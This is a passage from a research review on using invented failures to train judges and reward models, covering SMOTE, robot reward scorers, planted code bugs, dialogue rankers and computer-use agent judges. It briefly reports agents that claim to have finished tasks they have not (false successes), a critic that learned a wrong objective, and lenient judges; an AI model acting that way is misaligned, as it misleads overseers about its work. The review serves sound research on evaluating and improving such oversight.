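The best-known method for generating examples of a rare class is SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced in 2002. It takes an existing example, picks one of its five nearest neighbours in the same class, and creates a new example at a random point on the line between them. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite SMOTE, half of them from outside computer science.

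SMOTE builds new points only from existing ones, without outside knowledge from a simulator or reviewer. It assumes that any point between two failures is also a failure. In a theoretical analysis that Intharah and colleagues review, Sakho and colleagues found that SMOTE tends to copy the original examples when it has default settings and plenty of data, and that it produces hardly any points near the outer edge of the rare class. Its main effect should therefore be to give the original examples more weight, with a little smoothing.

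The original paper, *SMOTE*, compares the method with changing the decision threshold and reports better results for SMOTE combined with discarding some common cases, but only for one decision-tree method on one dataset. The largest independent benchmark, by Kovács in 2019, also favours SMOTE. Across 104 datasets, SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random failure above a random ordinary case. It does not depend on any threshold, so these gains cannot come from a hidden change in how the two kinds of error are weighted. SMOTE therefore helps weaker learners, but Kovács did not test strong ensemble methods or tuned thresholds.

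*To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (Elor and Averbuch-Elor, 2022) compared balancing the data with tuning the decision threshold, using F1, a score that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, balancing considerably improved every classifier. With a tuned threshold, balancing helped only the weak classifiers, and the strongest did best with a tuned threshold and no balancing.

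Intharah and colleagues found the same pattern in their own benchmark. SMOTE beat unmodified data in 83.5% of comparisons on a threshold-dependent measure, but in only 49.7% on AUC. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on the threshold-dependent measure. In published papers, new variants of SMOTE beat the original SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons with a clear winner. This is weak evidence, because the variants' inventors ran the tests, and about half of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues audited chose settings using results on the evaluation data. They also estimate that 37% of applications create synthetic points before splitting off the test set, which leaks information about the test cases into training. A review of research on premature birth found this mistake in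 more than 20 studies with near-perfect scores, and the scores fell sharply when the reviewers corrected it.

Resampling can harm *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies. A model trained on data with 50% failures will overestimate the risk when the actual failure rate is 1%. Doctors and patients often act on the predicted risk itself, so Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained a range of clinical models on ten datasets with 605,842 patients, using the original data and three ways of balancing the classes. None of the balancing methods improved AUC, and SMOTE lowered it by 0.01. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, got worse by 0.029 to 0.080. By comparison, if 4% of patients have a condition, a model that predicts a 4% risk for everyone has a Brier score of only 0.038.

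Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, is more lenient towards SMOTE. In tests on five public datasets with random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE increased the average calibration error by only 0.009, and Liu judges that its gains in ranking usually outweigh this. Discarding common cases until the classes balanced did far more damage, raising the error from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one. Liu blames this largely on the small training sets that remain, but also reports that a formula correcting for the changed class proportions repairs the calibration, which suggests that the proportions account for much of the damage.

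The same formula does not correct for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Fitting a new curve from the model's scores to real outcomes worked for Liu in both cases, but simulations by Carriero and colleagues, cited by Andersen and colleagues, found that such recalibration does not always work. A developer can avoid needing a correction by leaving the class proportions unchanged, and the evidence favours doing so for tabular data and a strong learner. The evidence is less informative about images, video or text. It also gives no reason to avoid synthetic failures that bring in outside knowledge, as the moved coins did.

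### When the data are the specification

The distinction between a gap and a wrong objective assumes that the objective exists separately from the data. In CoinRun it did, because a line of code rewarded the agent for getting the coin. A learned reward model has no such line. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip after people had compared hundreds of pairs of videos and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. There was no formula for a backflip, so the objective was defined only by those comparisons and by how the reward model generalized to cases between them.

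A dataset can specify rules that nobody intended. According to Rudner and Toner, Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired in the past, so the tool learned to give high ratings to candidates who resembled them. It marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain", although nobody had written a rule about women. More résumés from the same hiring record would only have reinforced this pattern.

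A learned judge may also learn the wrong standard from correct feedback. Each CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and a *critic* that predicted future reward and guided the first part's training. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. It gave the highest values to the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Its predictions had been accurate in training because the coin was always by the end wall.

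In that experiment, the game rather than the critic gave the reward, and it gave it only for the coin. But suppose a developer froze the critic and used its values as the reward for a new agent. That agent's best policy would be to reach the wall and stay there. Moving the coin in the new agent's levels would no longer help, because its reward wouldn't depend on the coin. The coverage gap in the critic's training would have become a wrong objective for the agent.

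For the robot that knocked the lid into the bowl, unlimited data would therefore affect the scorer and the controller differently. If the scorer's only fault is that its training videos lack collisions, adding collision videos with low scores will fix it. But more practice against the unrepaired scorer would only make the controller better at earning a score that doesn't penalize collisions. Invented runs in which the robot knocks the bowl might teach the controller to avoid the bowl, but the scorer would still give high scores to runs in which the robot hits a glass.

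## Can failures made from successful runs teach a model to judge robots?

If a scorer's training videos contain no failures, the easiest way to get some is to edit the successes. Lee and colleagues built RoboReward this way from the successful demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment. They describe the method as the inverse of hindsight experience replay, an older technique that gives a robot credit for whatever it achieved when it failed at its assigned task. RoboReward uses a success at one task as an example of failure at another.

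### Changing the instruction or cutting the video

To relabel a video, the pipeline gives GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, one frame per second and prompts it to describe what the robot did. GPT-5 mini then plans four new instructions that the same video would satisfy to different degrees, and a small text model writes them out. The original instruction keeps its grade of 5. A 4 means that the robot missed one minor requirement, such as leaving a cloth under the object. A 3 means that it made good progress but left a major requirement or several requirements unmet, and a 2 means that it made a small change in the right direction. GPT-5 mini checks the new instructions against these definitions, and the pipeline generates a new set if the grades don't fit.

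Clipping keeps the original instruction but ends the video at an early, middle or late point. For example, if the task is to put a mug in the sink and the video stops while the mug is in the air, the clip gets a low or middling grade. GPT-5 mini checks these grades too.

The rubric covers only the final scene, so a robot that bumps a bowl without moving it and then puts the lid down correctly could still earn a 5.

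Lee and colleagues added 7,337 of RoboArena's human-scored runs, which brought the training set to 45,072 examples. They used it to fine-tune the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba that takes images and text.

### What the invented failures added

Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller model without some of the edited videos to measure how much those videos contributed. The table gives the average distance between the model's grade and the correct one, so an error of 1 means the model is off by one grade on average. The first row shows Qwen3-VL before any of this training.

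| Training data for the 4B model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus relabelled and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

The edited videos cut the error on the whole benchmark from 1.450 to 0.845, but a model with no robot training already did better than 1.450. Every demonstration in the second row came with a grade of 5, so the model trained on them probably learned to give high grades to anything that didn't look like a RoboArena run. Much of the improvement from the edited videos came from undoing this damage. The full mixture's error was 0.187 lower than the untrained model's.

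The benchmark also favours the edited videos. Its overall error is the average over 23 equally weighted groups of test videos, and only one of them is RoboArena. The other 22 come from successful demonstrations, so the same pipeline made every failure in them by relabelling or clipping. Lee and colleagues kept the original tasks in the training and test sets separate, and the model still had to compare each new instruction with what the robot did. The result therefore shows that the model learned to recognise these kinds of constructed failure in new tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about failures such as fumbled grasps and spilled nuts.

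People verified the test set, but verification can't make a clipped success resemble a failure that a robot would produce. One annotator watched each video, saw the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, and accepted or rejected the example. This should remove many wrong labels, although an annotator who has just read an argument for a grade may be too ready to agree with it. Discarding every disputed example may also have left the benchmark with clearer cases than a robot would meet in use.

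On RoboArena, where the failures are natural, the edited videos made almost no difference to the error, which was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. Lee and colleagues argue that the edited videos supply the breadth that RoboArena, with its single platform, lacks. They may be right, but their benchmark has no natural failures from other robots to test this.

All three trained versions in the table had also learned from RoboArena's own training runs. A developer who has no natural failures would learn more from an experiment that trained a model on the edited videos alone and tested it on RoboArena. If the error fell well below 0.929, the model would have learned something about real failures from the edits.

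### Training robots with the scores

An imperfect scorer may still be good enough to train a robot. In simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate scorers generally produced better controllers, with a correlation of 0.83. They also found that the robot trained faster with a learned five-grade score than with a learned verdict of success or failure.

They then trained a real robot arm to put a toy monkey on a towel and to open a drawer. The reward came from a person, the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for reasoning about robots. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

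| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward was clearly the better of the two automatic scorers. For example, Gemini gave a 5 to a run that left the drawer closed, a 2 to one that opened it, and a 5 to one in which the monkey was still hanging above the towel. With only 20 trials, the gap between RoboReward and the person on the drawer task is two trials. The experiment shows that RoboReward is useful, but not how much the invented failures contribute, because Lee and colleagues did not train a robot with a version of RoboReward built without the edited videos.

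Liang and colleagues, who built the competing scorer Robometer, got less encouraging results. In their test on a different robot, training with the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward raised success from 20% to 55%, while training with Robometer raised it to 85%. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. This is surprising because relabelling is meant to teach the model to recognise such mistakes, and the pipeline's example of a grade 1 is a robot that handles the wrong object.

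They also compared the scorers on 976 videos that none of the models had trained on, checking whether each model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at a task in the right order. On their measure of agreement, which runs from −1 to 1, the smaller version of RoboReward scored 0.50 and the larger version 0.47. The larger version had been far more accurate on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, but that advantage did not carry over to these videos.

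Robometer's own ablation separates edited and real failures better than RoboReward's does. With training on progress scores alone, agreement was 0.31. It rose to 0.54 when Liang and colleagues added preference pairs without using any failed runs, for example by setting a video against its rewound version or against a video of another task. It rose again to 0.64 when they added real and simulated failed runs. Constructed comparisons therefore helped a good deal on videos of actual robots, and recorded failures still contained something that the comparisons had not supplied. (Some of the first gain may come from learning by comparison itself, since that step changed the loss as well as the data.)

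### Playing a success backwards

ReWiND, a method by Zhang and colleagues, plays a successful video forwards to a random point and then backwards for a random number of frames. If a 100-frame video plays forwards to frame 60 and then back to frame 40, the target score rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. A model can't fit this target by assuming that the score always rises with time. ReWiND also pairs videos with unrelated instructions and sets the target to zero throughout.

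A network given the position of every frame can take a shortcut by counting frames, so Zhang and colleagues mark only the first one. When they marked every frame, the model's scores tracked successful videos of new tasks more closely, but it became worse at ranking failed attempts, so evaluating it only on successes would have led them to choose the wrong design.

ReWiND tested rewinding on 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training set. Each task had two failures, two near successes and two successes, collected from a controller at different points in its training. ReWiND's scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the correct order, which dropped to 0.56 without rewinding. The test is small and simulated, but its failures came from a robot learning by trial and error rather than from rewinding, so it is better evidence than most of RoboReward's benchmark.

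Zhang and colleagues also trained a real two-armed robot on five tasks. After about an hour of practice with ReWiND's scores, average success rose from 12% to 68%, compared with a rise from 8% to 10% with a competing scorer. A person watched the practice and signalled each success, which earned the robot a bonus, so ReWiND's scores had to guide the robot towards the goal without having to detect whether it had got there.

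Some rewound videos are physically impossible. Zhang and colleagues argue that a robot will never produce such a video, so it doesn't matter how the model scores it. This is a fair answer to the worry that impossible videos do harm, but it doesn't show whether rewinding covers the failures that robots do produce.

### Failures that no edit can show

Relabelling, clipping and rewinding all reuse frames from successful runs. If the lid never touches the bowl in any of those runs, these edits can't show the model what a collision looks like. A rewound grasp shows the gripper lowering the cup and letting go of it neatly, whereas a cup that slips falls faster and may roll away or knock something else over.

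*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that relabelling instructions teaches a model to tell one task from another, whereas a robot that puts a book on the wrong shelf is attempting the right task and gets one detail wrong.

Tian and colleagues argue that edited successes cannot faithfully represent the most common failures in real use, which arise as a robot responds to the results of its own earlier actions. They tested three scorers on 723 RoboArena tasks, with two to six runs of each. The scorers were ReWiND; GVL, which asks a general-purpose model (here GPT-5) to score the frames in shuffled order; and Dopamine, a model fine-tuned on progress labels. For every pair of runs that people had scored differently, the team checked whether each scorer gave the higher score to the same run as people did.

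When judging robots picking up and placing objects, the three scorers agreed with people in 72% to 77% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects to a new position and for pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of real failures in training. As tasks get harder, success depends more on how the robot does the job and less on whether an object ends up in roughly the right place.

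The decline is a serious problem for users of these scorers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of edited failures. According to Tian and colleagues, only ReWiND depends on edited failures, and the other two scorers got worse as well. Their version of ReWiND had also learned only from Open X-Embodiment, with no demonstrations from the places where the test runs took place. Zhang and colleagues had found that leaving out such demonstrations reduced ReWiND's ranking correlation from 0.82 to 0.18 in their simulated tasks. Tian and colleagues also scored each run by adding up its frame scores, which can favour a slow run over a quick one, and they had only 47 tool-use tasks, compared with 427 pick-and-place tasks.

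In November 2026, a survey by Liang and colleagues reported a larger test on natural failures. They compared 27 scorers on 1,117 videos of robots running learned controllers, and marked the moments when a robot undid some of its progress, such as by knocking over a shelf it had just filled. RoboReward was useful for sorting finished runs. The tenth of runs it graded highest contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth. But when it graded each run as it unfolded, the 4-billion-parameter version registered only 4% of the steps at which the robot lost progress, partly because its five grades are too coarse and because Lee and colleagues built it to grade whole runs. A developer could reasonably use it to pick out good demonstrations, but not to tell a robot when it has just made a mistake.

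No scorer in the survey detected lost progress reliably, including the newest general-purpose models. Those models often detected when a robot dropped something, but their detection of misplaced objects was barely better than their own base rate. Specialised scorers did better on misplaced objects, though none caught more than half. The lid and bowl example is one of these harder cases, because the motion looks like progress unless the scorer also checks what the instruction forbids.

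A simulator can produce failures that editing successful runs cannot. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) switches off a simulated robot's collision avoidance, shifts its grasp so that the gripper closes on air, or twists its hand as it carries an object until the object falls. The target score rises until the accident, then declines, and starts to rise again if the robot recovers.

On a scale from 0 to 1, DenseReward's average error was 0.081, against 0.230 for the larger RoboReward. On videos from real robots, the errors were 0.259 and 0.484. Some of the gap between the models must come from how the test was scored, because the correct answers follow DenseReward's own scoring scheme and RoboReward learned to grade complete runs by a different one. DenseReward's much larger error on real videos suggests that simulated accidents don't fully prepare a model for real ones. Invented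 errors in code and text have the same problem.

### Showing a model real failures

Tian and colleagues also tested whether real failures would improve a scorer. They used only GVL because they could add examples to its prompt without retraining it. In the simplest version, the prompt included a language model's text summary of common failures at the task, based on comments from RoboArena's human evaluators. A second version added frames from real failed runs, and a third also gave a score for each moment of a failed run.

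RoboArena has no moment-by-moment scores, so Tian and colleagues used GVL to produce them. They took two runs that a person had compared and used GVL to score both ten times. They kept a set of scores that ranked the two runs as the person had, and used the worse run's scores as the example.

Descriptions alone made little or no difference. Adding the frames improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as placing and pushing, where failures are easy to see. On pouring and tool use, frames were not enough, but scored examples improved accuracy by about 10%. When a robot dropped a wiper partway through one run, GVL lowered its score sharply only if it had been given a scored example.

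This supports the claim that a scorer benefits from seeing failures and from knowing how bad people consider them. It doesn't show that real failures are better than invented ones, because no version of the prompt contained rewound, clipped or simulated failures. The examples also came from the tasks GVL then had to judge, and a robot starting a new task would have no such examples. Prompting one model can't show whether the gains would hold for a model trained on many failures and then used on new tasks.

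Tian and colleagues still want to use synthetic failures. They call for better simulators, and for video models that can generate a range of failures from a few real ones. Ideally, a robot's failures in use would improve the simulator, which would then produce many variations on them to train the scorer before the robot went back to work.

### Other explanations for the poor scores

Tian and colleagues argue that missing sensors cannot explain why the models systematically give bad robot runs high scores. Cameras don't record how hard a gripper squeezes or whether a joint grinds, but people can judge these runs accurately without touch or force readings. This argument works well for touch and less well for the camera's position. In Liang and colleagues' survey, more than a third of single camera views gave incomplete evidence about the task, and nearly every scorer became less accurate when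 the decisive part was hidden. More failure videos from the same bad angle wouldn't do much to fix this.

Others might prefer to leave the training data unchanged and have the scorer output its uncertainty, so that a person can check the doubtful cases. Tian and colleagues object that a developer who has only successes cannot measure how often the scorer approves a failure. They are right, for much the same reason that Gold's learner could not discover from correct examples that its guess was too large. But measuring an error rate takes far fewer failures than training does. With a random sample of 100 real failures, a developer can estimate the share that the scorer wrongly approves to within about ten percentage points.

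Tian and colleagues argue that the plentiful accident footage general-purpose models may have seen online rarely shows robots and doesn't come with judgements about which robot behaviour deserves a penalty. Their experiment gives this some support, since GPT-5 had presumably learned what spilling and dropping were but still needed examples to score them properly.

The last alternative is to replace the learned score with a rule that a program can check. A rule written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, could require the lid to stay at least a centimetre from the bowl until it reaches the table. This would penalise the collision directly, but someone has to think of each rule, and the robot has to be able to measure the distance. Tian and colleagues consider such rules hard to extend to everything a robot might meet in a home, and expect them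 to work alongside learned scorers.

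## Do invented errors resemble the errors that systems really make?

DenseReward, the robot scorer trained on simulated accidents, made errors about three times as large on real videos as on simulated ones. This gap is easier to study in computer code. A developer can plant a bug in seconds, public repositories contain thousands of bugs that programmers made by accident, and a program's tests often show whether it works. Researchers can therefore train a judge on planted bugs and test it on real ones.

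Suppose a developer takes 1,000 correct programs, has a language model add a bug to a copy of each, and trains a judge to tell the copies from the originals. Every program with a bug is also one that a model has edited, so the judge can get a perfect score by recognising the edits. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark of security flaws injected into existing code, warns that such flaws may bring sudden changes of style with them. A judge that relies on these *traces of construction* will miss real bugs, which don't have them. (A robot video played backwards has traces too, such as a dropped object that rises into the gripper.)

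An invented error can also be too easy. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system that produces tasks for coding agents, notes that a small local edit usually makes a test fail close to the edit, and that the task description often reveals the cause. According to *BugGen* (2025), automatic tools that swap operators in hardware designs produce trivial and repetitive bugs. Engineers who plant bugs by hand favour the parts of a design they know best, where the existing checks are concentrated.

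An invented error may also turn out not to be an error. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" does no harm if the two values are never equal, so the example is wrongly labelled as negative. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of hardware designs, found a related problem. Most of the models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one generator, but an audit then found faults in the simulations that had supplied the labels.

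### Detectors trained on planted bugs

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studies small neural networks that look for simple mistakes in Python code, such as using the wrong variable. One network, trained on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a planted bug, was close to perfect on a test built the same way. Real bugs from GitHub then replaced the planted ones in the test. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell by only 7%, but recall, the share of bugs found, fell by 56%. When the test also included a realistic amount of correct code, precision dropped to 3%.

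That last figure mostly reflects how rare real bugs are, rather than how good the planted bugs were. The team's main test for wrong variables has 336 real bugs and 61,539 correct functions. A detector trained only on planted bugs found 119 of the real bugs and raised false alarms on about 3,350 of the correct functions, or 5.4%. In a test with equal numbers of real bugs and correct functions, the same detector would have a precision of about 87%. The fall in recall is a better measure of how far the planted bugs differed from real ones.

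To fix this, He and colleagues propose training in two phases, first on a large balanced set of planted bugs and then on a few hundred real bugs among a great deal of correct code. The table shows the results on real code for two kinds of mistake.

| Training data | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
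| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Planted and real bugs in one mixture | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
| Planted bugs, then rare planted bugs | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Planted bugs, then rare real bugs | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

The bottom two rows differ only in whether the bugs in the second phase are planted or real, so comparing them isolates the effect of realism. For wrong operators, using 872 real bugs raised recall from 6% to 44% and nearly doubled precision. The planted bugs were still useful, since the detector trained only on real wrong-variable bugs reported no bugs at all. Training on planted and real bugs in a single mixture worked badly, probably because real bugs then made up less than 1% of the buggy examples.

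These planted bugs were crude, chosen at random from all the possible ones. But the team also tried BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to plant while it trains the detector. With a different type of network, the detector trained on BugLab's bugs had a precision of 1% for wrong variables and 3% for wrong operators. That was slightly worse than with random planting, though recall was higher.

### OpenAI's critic

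*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write code reviews. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several reviews of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

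Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a human rater had already noticed. This gap exaggerates how much worse CriticGPT does on the natural bugs, which are unfamiliar to it, because people find those bugs easier and so write better reviews of them.

More worryingly, training a judge on invented errors in which some types are rare can make it stop reporting errors that it used to report. McAleese and colleagues found that the version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its reviews could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers attribute this partly to greater caution, since the critic also made fewer false claims, and partly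 to a smaller training budget. The final version searched through 28 candidate reviews and favoured longer ones, which made its reviews more complete.

Even so, training on inserted bugs helped CriticGPT with natural ones. It found more of the problems in naturally buggy code than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and it made fewer false claims. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The team suspects that contractors agree more about which review is better when they know of a specific bug it should mention. If so, much of the value of an inserted bug came from knowing exactly where it was, which doesn't require the bug to be typical.

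To check whether inserting bugs left other traces in the code, the team trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, which rules out a very obvious trace. Larger ones did better, but they may have succeeded by detecting the bugs, so their results don't show whether subtler traces remain. A better test would be to have a classifier separate inserted bugs from natural ones, since both groups contain errors.

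Somebody had already noticed every natural bug in the main test. On hard competition problems, where people struggled to tell a correct program from a faulty one, an early version of the critic gave them no significant help. Results were better on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic flagged a problem in one of these answers, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a substantial problem. Without the critic, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers. Some of that difference must come from the critic selecting which answers to send for review, though good selection is also useful.

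### Bugs that nobody meant to plant

McAleese and colleagues admit that their inserted bugs were quite different from natural ones, and suggest training models to insert bugs. Later work has found that asking a model for a bug also causes problems. In some runs, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025, *BugPilot*) told a coding agent to plant a bug. In others, they told it to add a feature without breaking anything, and kept the result if an existing test then failed.

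The deliberate bugs were concentrated in a few types, such as faulty bookkeeping, while the mix of accidental bugs was closer to that in human-written code. The team then trained models to fix bugs, using successful repairs as examples. The model trained on accidental bugs did 2% better on real GitHub issues than models trained on other sets of bugs, with about half the training data.

This is indirect evidence about judges, since the model was learning to repair code. Realism also may not have caused the gain. The accidental bugs changed 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the real issues and 1.3 for the deliberate bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 71% of the real issues, 55% of the deliberate bugs and 41% of the accidental ones. The deliberate bugs were therefore closer to the real issues in size and difficulty, and the accidental ones may have been better training material because they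 were harder.

Other recent methods also aim to produce difficult bugs. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) turns an agent's failed repairs into new bugs, which resemble the mistakes programmers make when trying to fix something. It also trains a bug-writing agent, and penalises bugs that the repairing agent finds much too easy or much too hard. *SWE-Hub* uses one agent to break the agreements between distant parts of a program, and another to write a report that describes only the symptoms a user would see.

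*RTLReviewBench* has the most direct comparison for judges. Twelve language models reviewed the same hardware designs with either a planted bug or a real one, which a language model had introduced while trying to produce a working design. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). The difference is statistically clear, but both rates are low. The reviewers' main fault was rejecting correct designs, which they did about 22% of the time. More realistic bugs would not reduce that figure. Training such a reviewer on correct designs that look suspicious would make more sense.

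### Acceptable answers marked as failures

Some chatbots generate several replies at each turn and use a ranking model to pick one. To train the ranker, developers often treat the reply given in the original conversation as correct and draw random replies from other conversations as negatives. Many of these negatives are obviously off topic, but others, such as "That's great, tell me more", would have been acceptable.

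*A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of synthetic negative with chatbot replies that people had marked as inappropriate. It measured how often the ranker's first choice was an acceptable reply.

| Negatives used in training | First choice acceptable |
|---|---|
| Random replies from other conversations | 49% |
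| Random replies, half from the same conversation | 51% |
| Correct replies with some words replaced by a model | 53% |
| Replies similar in meaning to the correct one | 53% |
| Generated replies that people had rejected | 63% |

Adding more synthetic negatives improved the ranker up to a point and then made it worse. The best number per turn was 5 for random replies from other conversations and 10 for replies with replaced words. Hedayatnia and colleagues suspect that some acceptable replies were labeled as negatives. If 5% of random replies are acceptable, then about 23% of turns have at least one wrong label with 5 negatives, and about 64% do with 20.

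However, 5% of the negatives have wrong labels in both cases, so wrong labels explain the decline only if the benefit of the correct negatives levels off before the harm from the wrong ones does. That is plausible, because a ranker soon learns all it can from replies that are obviously off topic. But nobody checked the synthetic negatives by hand, so the explanation remains a guess. The rejected replies came from the same generators as the replies in the test, so the experiment also can't show how much of their ten-point advantage came from human checking.

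A later experiment gives a better idea of how much the labels matter. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, trained a critic for agents that operate computers. It looks at the screen and the agent's proposed action, and decides whether the action is right. The team made negatives from successful runs by following recipes for four kinds of error:

- The agent types before it has clicked on the text field, repeats a click, or keeps scrolling at the end of a page.
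- It lands on an unexpected screen and does anything other than go back.
- It stops before finishing the task, or carries on afterwards.
- It clicks on the wrong button or link.

They then trained one critic on 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 of these constructed negatives, and another on the same number of correct actions and 50,000 negatives that GPT-4o had identified as errors. They tested the critics on 738 actions that a model had proposed and people had judged. Without any of this training, the critic was right 58.3% of the time. Constructed negatives raised this to 60.0%, and GPT-4o's negatives lowered it to 55.4%.

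Wu and colleagues blame noise in GPT-4o's labels, which is reasonable because GPT-4o was right on only 62.2% of the test actions. The differences are small. Training on the constructed negatives gained 13 correct answers out of 738, while training on GPT-4o's lost 21. On F1, which combines precision and recall, both beat the untrained model's 66.2, with 67.3 for GPT-4o's negatives and 69.4 for the constructed ones. The experiment suggests only that artificial errors with fairly reliable labels can be better than more natural ones with poor labels. A stronger judge than GPT-4o might reverse the result.

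The recipes also produce some wrong labels. For example, an agent on an unexpected screen might sensibly press "home" instead of "back", and two different links may lead to the same page. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out examples whose labels didn't match its own, but a filter that is often wrong can't reliably find the wrong labels.

### Collecting real failures

An alternative to inventing errors is to let agents fail and keep the recordings. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *OSReward* for judges that decide whether an agent has completed a whole task. They first tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs that people had labelled, and found that the models shared a bias towards leniency. In two-thirds of their errors, the models accepted an unfinished task. They were especially prone to accept a *false success*, in which the agent says it has finished when it has not.

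Labelling by hand had taken about 800 hours, so the team needed a less laborious method for the training set. They collected runs from agents in five model families, had several strong models judge each run, and kept only the runs on which almost all of those models agreed. This left about 97,000 training examples. They trained two judges on these. The smaller, with 9 billion parameters, caught 60% of failed runs before training and 86% after. On a set of especially deceptive runs, its score rose from 14% to 58%. But the share of successful runs that it recognised fell from 99% to 87%.

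Those figures reflect a second stage of training, which Sun and colleagues added because false successes remained a problem after supervised training on the real failures. They picked cases that the model judged correctly on only some attempts, and used reinforcement learning to reward the correct verdicts. They don't report results for the two stages separately, so we don't know how much the second one helped.

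The selection of training examples may explain why this error remained. The judges that voted on the labels also tend to accept an agent's claim that it has finished. A convincing false claim would therefore either split the vote and be left out of the training set, or win enough votes to be labeled a success. The remaining failures would mostly be ones that strong judges could already identify easily. Real failures show no signs of having been constructed, but a developer who can label only the clear ones will still end up with a training set that is too easy.

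Invented errors might help with this gap. Sun and colleagues found that judges depend heavily on the agent's written account of what it did. Removing that account changed 23% of verdicts, while changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. A developer could cut successful runs short and add a confident claim that the task was complete. The labels would be fairly reliable, and a judge that trusted the agent's account would get these examples wrong. OS-Oracle's method for constructing examples of stopping too early does something similar for single actions, but neither team compared constructed false successes with collected ones.

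### Searching for the judge's own mistakes

A recipe for inventing errors requires someone to guess which errors a judge will miss. REFORM, a method from *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), searches for them instead. It starts with a reward model and a set of preference pairs, and uses two language models to write new responses. The first has learned from the pairs to write responses that people prefer. At each step, REFORM takes this model's most likely next words and favours those that lower the reward model's score, so the result should be a good response with an undeservedly low score. The second has learned from the same pairs with the preferences reversed, and REFORM favours words that raise the score, to produce a bad response that the reward model scores highly.

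REFORM keeps a new response only if the reward model misranks it against the original response it is paired with. It adds these corrected pairs to the training data and trains a new reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang applied the method to the 5% of pairs they expected to influence training most.

The search was better at finding good responses with low scores than random edits or prompts based on a list of relevant attributes. It was about as good as these simpler methods at finding bad responses with high scores. The new reward model was more robust, on average, when another language model padded the responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but slightly less robust to changes in capitalization. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

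This shows that a search can find errors that a recipe would miss, but not that those errors are more useful for training. Pathmanathan and Huang compare the new reward model with the original, not with one trained on the same number of errors from a recipe. Their robustness tests also use artificial changes, so they don't show how the model would do on the mistakes chatbots make in use.

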